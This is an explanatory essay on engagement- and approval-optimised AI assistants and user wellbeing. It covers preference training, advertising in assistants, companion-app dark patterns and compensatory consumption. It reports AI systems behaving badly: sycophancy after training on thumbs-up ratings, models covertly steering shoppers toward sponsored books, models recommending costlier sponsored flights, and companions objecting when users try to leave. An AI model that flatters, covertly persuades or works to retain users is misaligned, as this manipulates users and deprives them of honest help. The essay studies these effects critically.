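# How AI assistants optimised for engagement or approval affect users' wellbeing and deeper needs

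## What engagement and approval optimisation are, and how wellbeing is measured

AI assistants are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. People use general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, mostly for tasks and information. A smaller group of products, AI companions such as Replika and Character.AI, offers friendship, romance or emotional support. After a model's initial training, companies adjust it further towards what people like and, in some cases, towards what brings them back. The resulting model may not be good for its users, because people often like and return to things that do them little good.

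### How many people use assistants, and for what

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in all. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in early 2025.

People use ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks. In 2025, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues sorted more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites their finding that practical guidance made up 28.8% of use, information-seeking 24.4% and writing 23.9%. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages.

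Counting people instead of messages gives a different result. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults before a trial. Over the previous year, 33% had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social contact; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users (68%) turned to general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used a product designed for companionship. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race, but it came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and its users may well use AI more than other UK adults do.

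The 1.9% and the 33% are compatible, because anyone who has even one personal conversation in a year counts towards the 33%. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern within a single group of 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations they collected, yet only a fifth of the participants said they had never used AI for social purposes. Phang and colleagues found that a small number of ChatGPT users account for a disproportionate share of the emotional content, so we can learn little about someone who discusses their marriage with ChatGPT every night from a platform-wide figure.

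### How a chat model learns from preferences

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the usual sequence for training an assistant. Engineers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing. They then train it on examples of ideal responses, written by people or existing models. The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

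What the model becomes therefore depends heavily on where the scores come from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they come from people's preferences. Raters see two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. No team of raters could judge every response a model produces in training, so engineers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. A common way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B:

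P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. The chance rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The chat model is then trained to produce responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. A response can score highly because it is correct or kind, or because it merely seems so to a rater who reads it once.

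Paid raters usually work from written guidelines, and their tastes may differ from the public's. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta raised this objection in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* and replaced part of the raters' role with the reactions of real users. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The team assembled a million replies, oversampling hearted ones to make up 10% of the set, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. During reinforcement learning, they combined that score with two others, for helpfulness and for safety. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and, depending on the version, 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts.

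For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tended to affirm users whether or not they were right.

User behaviour can also shape an assistant after training has finished. Companies compare candidate versions in A/B tests, which give each version to a different group of users. In these tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and learned that by April 2025 an important measure was how many users returned daily or weekly. Users preferred the responses of one candidate for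 that month's update and were more likely to return to it each day. OpenAI released that version, although the team responsible for the model's tone thought something was off.

OpenAI considered return visits when choosing between finished versions. Neither its account nor the reporters' describes them as a reward during training. This is still optimisation, because a company that repeatedly keeps the version with the best return rate will end up with a model selected for return visits, even if the training code never refers to them.

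### Engagement and approval

An engagement-optimised assistant is trained or tuned to increase use, measured by such things as message count, session length or return visits. An approval-optimised assistant is trained or tuned to produce replies that users or raters mark as good when they read them. Engagement is what people do and approval is what they think of a reply, so one can easily be high while the other is low. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg, reads "seven minutes" and closes the app may fully approve of the reply but hardly engage at all. Someone who spends an hour and dozens of messages correcting the same mistake in a refund letter is highly engaged but unhappy with the replies.

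Companies often use one of these measures, approval or engagement, as a guide to the other. Han and colleagues list several signals that a company might train on, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, whether the user continues the conversation and whether the user returns the next day. They chose the heart reaction partly because it correlated with retention, which they defined as still being active 8 to 14 days after first use. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These links are modest. For a user with a 50% chance of staying, 8% higher odds means a chance of just under 52%, and ten percentage points is a very large increase for a reaction this rare. The analysis also can't show that liking the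 replies made people stay, since people who are enthusiastic from the start may both give hearts and return. But it does show how a company can come to train on an approval signal because it correlates with engagement.

High engagement isn't bad in itself. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and they probably often are. But a count of visits doesn't show whether people return because ChatGPT is useful or out of habit, and OpenAI has reasons to want a higher count either way. The reporters found that an internal OpenAI memo in October 2025 set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

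Both kinds of signal arrive quickly, which may matter more than how they differ. Users can rate a reply within seconds and return within days, while a regretted decision or a neglected friendship may take months to show. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a credit-assignment problem because the later an outcome arrives, the harder it is to tell which reply contributed to it, so training tends to favour plentiful, immediate signals. Kirk and colleagues similarly note that developers typically collect preferences from single interactions, although people use the product for months.

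### Wellbeing and needs

Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going, and philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a life go well. One view is that a life goes well to the extent that it contains enjoyment and lacks suffering. Another main view, which goes back to Aristotle, is that wellbeing is flourishing, or living and acting well and developing one's capacities, whether or not each moment is pleasant. Anderson and colleagues illustrate the difference with an athlete who is in real discomfort during a hard session and proud of it afterwards, and with someone who enjoys scrolling through social media over snacks while knowing that it isn't good for them. An assistant that cheers someone up for ten minutes has contributed to their wellbeing on the first view, but whether it has done so on the second depends on what happens afterwards.

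The best-known psychological account of what flourishing requires is self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards. They hold that everyone has three basic psychological needs.

- *Autonomy* is the sense that one's actions are one's own. A woman who takes an evening course because it interests her satisfies it; if she takes the same course to stop her father complaining, she does not.
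- *Competence* is the sense of being able to do things that matter, as when someone fixes a dripping tap after two failed attempts.
- *Relatedness* is closeness to people who care about one and about whom one cares. A colleague who notices that you have been quiet all week, and asks why, helps to meet it.

Autonomy here means acting willingly, which is different from being independent or getting one's way. A son who willingly looks after his mother acts autonomously despite his ties to her. Anderson and colleagues criticise current assistants for reducing autonomy to compliance with whatever the user types, when a challenge that the user remains free to reject may better serve their agency.

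A person can need something without wanting it. A sailor who doesn't crave fruit will still get scurvy without it. "Deeper needs" are psychological needs whose neglect harms a person even when they don't want what is missing. For example, someone who has drifted away from their friends may stop wanting company and still be worse off without it. If people have such needs, neither approval nor engagement can reliably reveal them, because both reflect what people want.

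Scholars disagree about which needs belong on the list. Abraham Maslow's hierarchy has five levels, from food and shelter to self-actualisation, and the Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef counted nine needs, including leisure and creation. Some critics doubt that autonomy matters as much in societies that prize duty to the family. Defenders of the theory answer that people act autonomously when they accept a duty willingly. One practical advantage of the three-need list is that researchers have a questionnaire for it.

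### The questionnaires

Almost all the evidence on wellbeing and AI comes from asking people about themselves, using standard sets of questions called scales. The main scales are these.

| Scale | What respondents report |
|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale (8 or 20 items) | How often they feel, for instance, that they lack companionship or are left out |
| WHO-5 (5 items) | How much of the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life |
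| PHQ-GAD-4 (4 items) | How often in the past two weeks low mood, loss of interest, nervousness or uncontrollable worry troubled them |
| Lubben-6 (6 items) | How many relatives and friends they are in touch with, can confide in and could call on for help |
| Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving | How far they agree that, for example, their life has purpose and they belong in their community |
| Need satisfaction and frustration | How far they feel free in what they do, capable and close to others, and how far they feel pressured, inadequate or shut out |

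The WHO-5 measures something fairly close to pleasant feeling, while the thriving inventory comes closer to measuring flourishing. The last scale treats frustration as more than a lack of satisfaction, since being deliberately left out by a friend is different from having a week without visitors.

The difference between the UCLA and Lubben scales matters most for judging whether assistants meet needs or only soothe them. The UCLA scale measures how lonely someone feels, while the Lubben scale is closer to a count of their social ties. An assistant that comforted someone every evening could lower their loneliness score while their circle of friends stayed the same size or shrank, and a study that measured only loneliness would record an improvement. Kirk and colleagues used the UCLA, WHO-5, PHQ-GAD-4 and Lubben scales together, 23 items in all, and found that the answers formed two clusters,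 which they labelled emotional health and social health. The correlation between the clusters was 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, so a person can do well on one and badly on the other. Phang and colleagues also measured emotional dependence and problematic use, which concern the person's relationship with the assistant rather than the rest of their life.

All of these scales rely on people noticing how they are doing. If someone has stopped feeling a need, their answers may barely reflect it, so there is reason to measure behaviour too, such as how many people they see in a day.

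### Reading an effect size

Wellbeing scales have different lengths and scoring rules, so a change of three points is hard to interpret without knowing how much people's scores usually differ. Researchers therefore divide the change by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out people's scores are. To compare two groups, they divide the difference between the group averages by the SD, and the result is often called Cohen's d. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

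Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to stay off AI assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations (SD) more among those who stopped for two weeks than among those who stopped for one day. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80 with an SD of ten points, that difference would be one point. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, about 54% of the one-day group would be lonelier than the average member of the two-week group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The estimate is also uncertain. The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a plausible range from roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD, or from almost nothing to just about "small".

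An average also doesn't show how an effect is distributed. An average improvement of one point on that scale could mean that everyone improved by one point, or that one person in ten improved by ten points and the other nine didn't change.

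## How marketing appeals to psychological needs

Companies were looking for people's unspoken needs long before they could measure engagement with chatbots. Marketers have long held that people buy a product for the needs it seems to serve as well as for what it does. For example, a cheap watch tells the time, but someone may pay a hundred times as much for one that makes him feel successful. If marketers are right, a company can sell a product by linking it to a need, whether or not the product meets that need.

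### From Dichter to Maslow

Ernest Dichter, a psychologist from Vienna, built a business on this idea in the United States from the late 1930s. Ordinary market surveys asked people why they bought things, but Dichter, who drew on Freud, thought people often didn't know. He had them talk at length about soap or cars and looked for motives they hadn't stated. In work for Chrysler, he concluded that men saw a convertible as a mistress and a sedan as a wife, so a convertible in the showroom window would draw in men who would then buy a sedan. He called his method motivational research and promised the "mobilisation and manipulation of human needs as they exist in the consumer".

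The journalist Vance Packard saw that promise as a threat. His bestseller about Dichter and his rivals, *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), lists eight needs that advertisers appealed to: emotional security, reassurance of worth, ego gratification, creative outlets, love objects, a sense of power, a sense of roots, and immortality. For example, a home freezer could cost a family more than it saved, but a full one reassured them that there would always be food in the house. Life insurance offered a husband a kind of immortality, since he would go on providing for his family after his death.

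Neither man had good evidence that such appeals worked. A second analyst could have read Dichter's interviews differently, and a rise in sales after a new campaign could have had other causes. Packard relied heavily on the persuaders' accounts of their own successes, and they had services to sell. James Vicary, a market researcher of the time, became famous for an experiment on advertising with messages shown too briefly to notice. In 1962 he admitted he had made it up to attract clients to his failing business.

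Marketing courses now tend to teach needs through Maslow's hierarchy. For example, an open textbook from the CAUL OER Collective explains that motivation starts with an unmet need and then presents Maslow's five levels. A marketer can use the levels to decide what to promise, such as safety for an alarm company, love for a dating site or esteem for a luxury car maker.

The hierarchy is popular, but Bridgman, Cummings and Ballard (2019) note in *Who Built Maslow's Pyramid?* that it has gained little support in empirical studies. In Scientific American's *Who Created Maslow's Iconic Pyramid?*, one of the three explained that the pyramid doesn't appear in Maslow's best-known works, but also acknowledged newer research that challenges the negative verdict on the hierarchy. The order of the needs is the doubtful part, since people who are short of money still want friends, and people who feel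 unsafe still care what others think of them. One can reject the order and still believe that people need safety, closeness and esteem. But the list alone gives a marketer little to go on, because the same phone can be sold as safety to a parent, belonging to a teenager and esteem to an executive.

### Whether marketing creates wants or serves them

Dichter spoke of needs that consumers already have. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, that many wants don't exist until producers create them. Economists justified ever more production by the urgency of the wants it satisfied, but Galbraith argued that production also creates wants, both because people copy their neighbours and because companies advertise. If so, satisfying those wants is no argument for producing more, and a richer society might be no better off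 than a poorer one. He compared economists who overlook this to a humanitarian who raises money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is running people over to keep the beds full. He also treated advertising as a rough test of urgency, since a hungry man doesn't need an advertisement to tell him that he wants food.

Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that people learn most of their wants from others but denied that this makes the wants unimportant. Nobody would want to read Jane Austen if nobody had ever written a novel, and schools deliberately give children a taste for literature, yet few people conclude that literature is worthless. Hayek also distinguished influencing wants from determining them. Every producer tries to influence consumers, but so do its rivals, and people also learn from one another's example. He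 conceded that if a producer could determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

Suppose someone downloads a companion app out of curiosity, chats with it every evening for a month and then misses it badly during a weekend without a signal. On Galbraith's view, relieving a craving that the app itself produced doesn't count as a benefit, so the user's return on Monday is no evidence that the app does them good. On Hayek's view, the user may have acquired a taste as worthwhile as a taste for novels. These views are compatible, because the origin of a want doesn't show whether satisfying it is good for someone.

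Galbraith's test of urgency also works badly for deeper needs, because people can have them without feeling them. If an isolated man joins a choir because of a poster, the poster has created a want that serves an urgent need. An AI companion could also use an existing need for closeness to create a want for that particular companion, but satisfying the want might do little for the need.

Hayek's two safeguards, rival offers and other people's example, may be weaker in a private chat. Friends can see someone's new car and say it was a waste of money, but they can't see a conversation with an AI companion unless the user shows them. This is an inference from Hayek's argument, and users can still switch products or ask a friend's opinion.

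### Experiments on matched appeals

If people differ in what moves them, an appeal that fits the person should persuade better than one that doesn't. To test this, researchers measure or predict people's traits, write different versions of a message and compare matched versions with mismatched or generic ones.

The best-known field test is by Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017), who predicted Facebook users' personalities and showed them advertisements written for extraverts or introverts, or for people more or less open to new experiences. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* reports that the campaigns reached over 3.5 million people. Advertisements that matched the viewer's personality brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. Purchases were rare, however. If 10 in every 100,000 viewers buy something, a 50% increase adds only five buyers.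 The team also could not randomly assign people to advertisements. Facebook's software shows each advertisement to the people it predicts will respond, so those who saw the matched versions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Survey experiments can randomise properly, but they often measure only what people think of a message. For *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky ran four studies in which a total of 2,851 participants each rated the persuasiveness of ten political advertisements on a five-point scale. People rated advertisements that matched their openness to experience as more persuasive, but the effects were small. The team justified using ratings with a meta-analysis in which ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, which means that they account for only about 17% of the variation in those outcomes.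 Warnings may not help much. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), a later study on the same trait, found that targeted advertisements kept an advantage even when people were warned.

Language models make it easy to write a different version of a message for each person. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write advertisements for Nike shoes to suit different personalities, and messages about exercise to suit people who mainly pursue gains or mainly avoid losses. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, personalised messages were more persuasive than non-personalised ones, though the advantage varied by trait.

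In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked 400 people to choose between personality-matched advertisements written by a model and by human experts. Preferences split almost evenly, at 51.1% to 48.9%. When the advertisements instead used general techniques, such as appeals to authority or to what most people do, 800 participants preferred the model's by 59.1% to 40.9%. Because the study compared model and human writers, it doesn't show how much personality matching adds. But it suggests that a model's skill with broad appeals may be more useful to advertisers than its skill with personal ones.

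*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared personalised donation appeals with generic ones in two studies, with money at stake. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other. In both, appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones.

These mixed results are typical of persuasion research. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices, such as whether to tell a story or to stress gains over losses. The typical average effect was a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly 0.2 SD. Even after the review accounted for several conditions, the range of effects expected in a new study included both positive and negative values, so the version that works better on average may still do worse in a particular case. There is little evidence specific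 to language models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation, while *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites large studies in which personalisation added little to a strong generic prompt.

Matching seems to give a small and unreliable advantage, which hardly supports Packard's picture of persuaders with secret access to people's motives. But most of these experiments matched a single message to a stable trait, such as openness to new experiences. An advertiser who knew about someone's immediate situation, such as having nobody to talk to that night, might do better.

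### When the product is a conversation

People often tell an AI assistant what they need, whereas a magazine advertiser has to guess. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* (2026) notes that users share more in open-ended conversations than they would in a search query, and that an appreciable portion of conversations with Claude are sensitive or deeply personal. Unlike a poster, an assistant can also change its approach when an appeal fails.

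The clearest evidence that conversation can change what people choose comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495, a fifth of which were randomly designated as "sponsored". Some participants used a search page with sponsored books at the top, and others chatted with one of five leading AI models.

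| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

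The last column shows average accuracy, with people who noticed no bias scored as zero. Chance alone would give about 20% in the middle column, so merely moving from search to chat made little difference. Adding the instruction to persuade made a large difference. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was not statistically significant.

The models personalised descriptions of sponsored books far more often than descriptions of other books, by 65 percentage points in the ordinary persuasion group. But adding caveats about the alternatives and describing them flatly were the techniques most strongly associated with success. These associations don't prove which techniques worked, because the models chose their own. Still, a persuasive assistant may gain more by making other options look dull than by finding a customer's hidden need.

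People who chatted were more satisfied with the experience than people who searched, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. Participants could also swap their book for a dollar, and about the same share kept it in every group. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models created genuine conviction. That seems too strong. Between 61% and 70% of each group preferred the dollar, although the average book cost $7.40, so few people can have cared much about their choice. People are easier to influence when so little is at stake, and one session of about eleven minutes can't show what happens over months of daily conversation.

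More personal conversations aren't always more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* found that varying an agent's emotional language and personality in charitable-giving experiments affected trust and empathy but didn't consistently change donations. By contrast, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), a model with demographic details about its opponents persuaded them more often than human debaters did. Nobody has yet shown that an assistant can identify an unmet need over weeks of chat and use it to sell something, although each step is plausible.

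### How companies advertise companion apps

Companion apps openly appeal to psychological needs. Replika's tagline is "The AI companion who cares", and Flourish calls itself a "24/7 Wellness Buddy", according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). In app-store descriptions quoted in *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026), Paradot promises "support, companionship, solace", Replika promises better mental wellbeing, and Nomi promises deeper relationships. This marketing offers relatedness and relief, which fits what psychologists call compensatory consumption, or buying something to offset a felt gap in one's life.

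Rauh and colleagues also examined how five popular companion apps sell to people who have already installed them. In November 2025 they followed a script through sign-up, free use and a paid subscription, and recorded 276 instances of "dark patterns", interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. Replika began with a long survey about the user's desires and mental health, and later placed the companion's avatar behind its subscription screens. Paradot told a user that it was creating memories of their chats, then asked for an upgrade when the user tried to see them. It also advertised a paid companion as "smarter, more emotionally aware". In three apps, users could raise their "relationship" level to unlock features such as greater intimacy.

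Ordinary advertisements sell a product by appealing to a need. Here, the companion that is supposed to meet the need also helps to sell the upgrade, and some companions object when users say they are leaving. Researchers found these designs in walk-throughs, but they used the apps only briefly and didn't measure how customers respond. The walk-throughs don't show whether Replika uses its mental-health questions to decide what to sell to whom, or whether lonely users pay more because of the avatar.

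### Advertising inside assistants

General-purpose assistants have begun to carry advertisements for other companies' products. OpenAI started testing them in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August the advertisements were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and had reached more than 40 countries.

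The advertisements appear below ChatGPT's answers for adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the system matches them to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to advertisements. Someone who asks about recipes might see a meal kit. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, adds that companies can describe the conversations where their product would be relevant, and that an auction weighs relevance and bids. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns. Dichter needed long interviews to learn what people wanted from a product, but ChatGPT's users supply much of that information when they ask for help.

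OpenAI states that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't see chats. If so, ChatGPT's system is very different from the persuasive bookseller, and the 61.2% figure is weak evidence about it. But this separation is a company's choice, and models readily promote products when an operator asks. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that most of 23 leading models, when gently nudged, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Users can partly defend themselves by asking for a table, a short request that cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, on average, across ten open models. OpenAI also plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users, which could make advertisements harder to tell apart from answers.

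Anthropic has kept advertisements out of Claude. It argues that even advertisements shown separately from the replies reward a company for keeping people in the chat, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. This argument favours Anthropic's own business, which earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, but it is reasonable because more conversations create more places for advertisements. *Ads are coming to ChatGPT* (Reece, 2026) quotes OpenAI's principle that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. OpenAI could still optimise for other measures of engagement, such as daily active users, which it aimed to increase in its 2025 memo. There is no public evidence that advertising has changed how OpenAI trains ChatGPT.

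OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated in November, prohibit advertisements in conversations that show loneliness, grief or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT, including dependence that displaces human support. They also prohibit advertisements for dating apps and adult companion apps. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that a model can reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. Even if it can, the rule applies to conversations rather than people, so someone who tells ChatGPT they are lonely can still see an advertisement when they ask for a recipe the next day.

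## Substitute goods and whether they meet the need behind them

Under OpenAI's advertising rules, relying on ChatGPT in place of human support is a warning sign. Economists have a standard test of whether people use one thing in place of another, but it doesn't measure whether the replacement meets the same need. Psychologists have studied that question using luxury watches, television characters and Facebook.

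### What makes two goods substitutes

Two goods are substitutes if people buy more of one when the other gets more expensive. Economists measure this with the cross-price elasticity of demand:

cross-price elasticity = % change in the quantity of A that people buy / % change in the price of B

If the price of coffee rises by 10% and people buy 4% more tea, the elasticity is 4/10, or 0.4. Goods are substitutes if this number is positive and complements, which people use together, if it is negative. For example, when printers get more expensive, people buy less ink.

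If a companion app halves its subscription fee and its users then go out with friends six evenings a month instead of eight, evenings out have fallen by 25% after a 50% price cut. The cross-price elasticity is −25/−50, or 0.5, so the app is a substitute for evenings out. If rail fares halve instead, and the same people give up two evenings out a month to visit their sisters, the elasticity is again 0.5. Visiting a sister probably meets the need for closeness at least as well as an evening in the pub. Two evenings with the app may or may not, and the elasticity can't show which, because it measures only the fall in evenings out.

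Many assistants have free versions, so time and effort often matter more than money when people choose between a chatbot and a friend. To see a friend, someone has to risk being turned down, pay a bus fare and give up an evening, while using a chatbot takes a few seconds. If the two are substitutes, people will see less of their friends as chatbots get easier to use, even if subscription prices stay the same.

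Economists usually explain demand by people's preferences and deliberately leave out their needs. Max-Neef, in *Development and human needs* (1992), accuses them of using preferences to avoid the subject. An economist could reply that people generally know what suits them better than an outsider does. This is a good argument for tea and coffee, because anyone who switches can taste the difference, but it is weaker when the harm from a bad substitute takes months to appear.

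### Five ways to compensate

*The Compensatory Consumer Behavior Model* (Mandel, Rucker and colleagues, 2016) reviews experiments on compensatory consumption and traces it to a "self-discrepancy", a gap between how people see themselves and how they want to be. In the model, an event opens the gap or draws attention to it. The person feels bad or keeps thinking about the gap, and turns to a product to try to get rid of it. Loneliness fits the model well, because a lonely person has less closeness than they want.

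Take Daniel, who moved to a new city in the spring. One Friday he sees a photo of his co-workers in a bar, realises that nobody invited him, and opens a chatbot. He could use it for any of the five strategies that Mandel and colleagues distinguish.

- *Direct resolution* tackles the cause of the gap. Kim and Gal made people feel short of power and found that they would pay more for a book called *Power and Influence for Dummies*. Daniel asks the chatbot to find a climbing club nearby, and goes on Tuesday.
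- *Symbolic self-completion* means acquiring signs of success in the area where one falls short. Wicklund and Gollwitzer found that business students with poor grades or few job offers were more likely to display expensive suits and watches. Daniel sets up a companion character who calls him her best friend.
- *Dissociation* means avoiding whatever is connected with the gap. Dalton and Huang found that people were more likely to forget advertisements linked to an identity that had just taken a knock. Daniel tells the chatbot that he has never been a people person and asks it to stop suggesting clubs.
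- *Escapism* is distraction. Cornil and Chandon found that sports fans ate food with more calories and saturated fat when their local team had lost than when it had won. Daniel plays out a detective story with the chatbot until two in the morning.
- *Fluid compensation* means proving oneself in some other area. Sobol and Darke found that people who had compared themselves with idealised models in advertisements went on to make more economically rational choices, which bolstered their sense of being intelligent. Daniel, who is good at chess, asks for hard puzzles and solves four.

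Only the trip to the climbing club is likely to bring Daniel any company. Yet he might give a thumbs-up in all five cases, and the detective story would produce by far the longest session. Even a transcript wouldn't be enough to fully distinguish the cases, since he could ask about the club and never go.

Which strategy people choose depends partly on which ones are available. Stone and colleagues had participants argue publicly for condom use and then recall times when they had failed to use condoms themselves. When participants could only donate to the homeless, 83% did. When they could either donate or buy condoms, 78% bought condoms and 13% donated. Most preferred to fix the actual problem when they could, which suggests that it matters whether a chatbot ever mentions the climbing club, although making friends is much harder than buying condoms. Mandel and colleagues caution that most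 experiments in this field offered people only one strategy, so there is little evidence on how people choose between them.

Soothing someone can sometimes help them solve their problem. Kim and Gal found direct resolution only among people who had first done a self-acceptance exercise, which separated their worth as a person from their performance. Daniel may need to calm down before he can face writing to a colleague. A kind conversation with a chatbot could help him do that, but it could also make him feel well enough that he no longer bothers to write.

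### Whether compensating works

Some experiments suggest that compensating relieves the feeling. Gao, Wheeler and Shiv made people doubt their intelligence and then offered them a fountain pen or candy. The doubters favoured the pen, which they associated with intelligence. This preference disappeared if they had already chosen among other items linked to intelligence, such as bookshop vouchers, so the earlier choice seems to have been enough to relieve the doubt. Rucker, Dubois and Galinsky found that giving a pen to people who felt powerless made them feel more powerful if the pen was associated with status, but not if it was associated with quality.

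The review's closest result on loneliness comes from Loveland and colleagues, who found that social exclusion strengthened people's need to belong and that consuming a nostalgic product weakened that need. The review counts this as a success, but a product that only dulled the wish for company would produce the same result. These experiments measured only participants' feelings or their next choice, so they could not show whether anyone became cleverer, more powerful or better loved.

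Compensating can also backfire. In *Perils of compensatory consumption*, Lisjak, Bonezzi and colleagues (2015) studied people who compensated in the same area as the threat, for example by choosing a product that symbolises intelligence after being made to doubt their own. In several experiments, these people later did worse at tasks that require self-control, such as resisting unhealthy food or doing demanding mental work. Lisjak and colleagues propose that rumination explains this effect, and they offer evidence for it. Someone who buys a difficult novel to feel clever may remember, each time they see it, why they bought it.

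If this carries over to loneliness, the companion that calls Daniel its best friend could keep reminding him that he has no human best friend, while the chess puzzles would not. But Mandel and colleagues report that the harm seems to disappear when other people validate the purchase, for instance by saying that the owner of such a book must be smart. Unlike a watch, a companion can tell Daniel all evening that he is wonderful company. It is an open question whether praise from the product itself works like praise from another person.

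Lisjak's result also needs some caution because self-control is difficult to study. In 2016, 23 laboratories jointly tested a better-known claim, that exerting self-control on one task weakens it on the next, and found almost no effect among more than 2,000 participants. Rumination is a different mechanism, so this failure doesn't refute Lisjak and colleagues, but it is a reason to repeat their experiments.

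Jonathan Levav, one of the psychologists who developed the five-strategy model, doesn't regard compensation as bad in itself. He told Smith (2017), in an article for Stanford's business school, that studying harder is a better response to a failed test than buying ice cream. But he also described a man who can afford a sports car and feels better whenever he drives it, and asked, "if you do it once and it works, is that bad?" He had doubts about doing it all the time, which are relevant to companion apps because most people who use one do so more than once.

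### Max-Neef's five kinds of satisfier

The compensation model deals with how people want to see themselves, whereas Max-Neef's scheme deals with needs and was meant for judging whole societies. He distinguishes needs from *satisfiers*, the activities, relationships and institutions through which people meet them, and from economic goods, the objects that make satisfiers work better or worse. For example, affection is a need, friendship is a satisfier and a telephone is a good. He holds that needs are the same in every culture but satisfiers differ, and he sorts satisfiers into five kinds. The third column of the table gives his examples, and the last column extends the idea to assistants.

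| Kind | What it does | Example | A comparable use of an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violator | Destroys the chance of meeting the need it is supposed to meet, and harms others too | An arms race, for protection | A companion offers affection and talks its user into cutting off her friends |
| Pseudo-satisfier | Gives a false sense of meeting a need | Status symbols, for identity | A man feels cared for every night but has nobody to call in an emergency |
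| Inhibiting satisfier | Meets one need, often too fully, and so obstructs others | An over-protective family, for protection | An assistant reassures a student about every decision, and she stops making any alone |
| Singular satisfier | Meets one need and leaves the rest alone | Insurance, for protection | An assistant explains a letter from the tax office |
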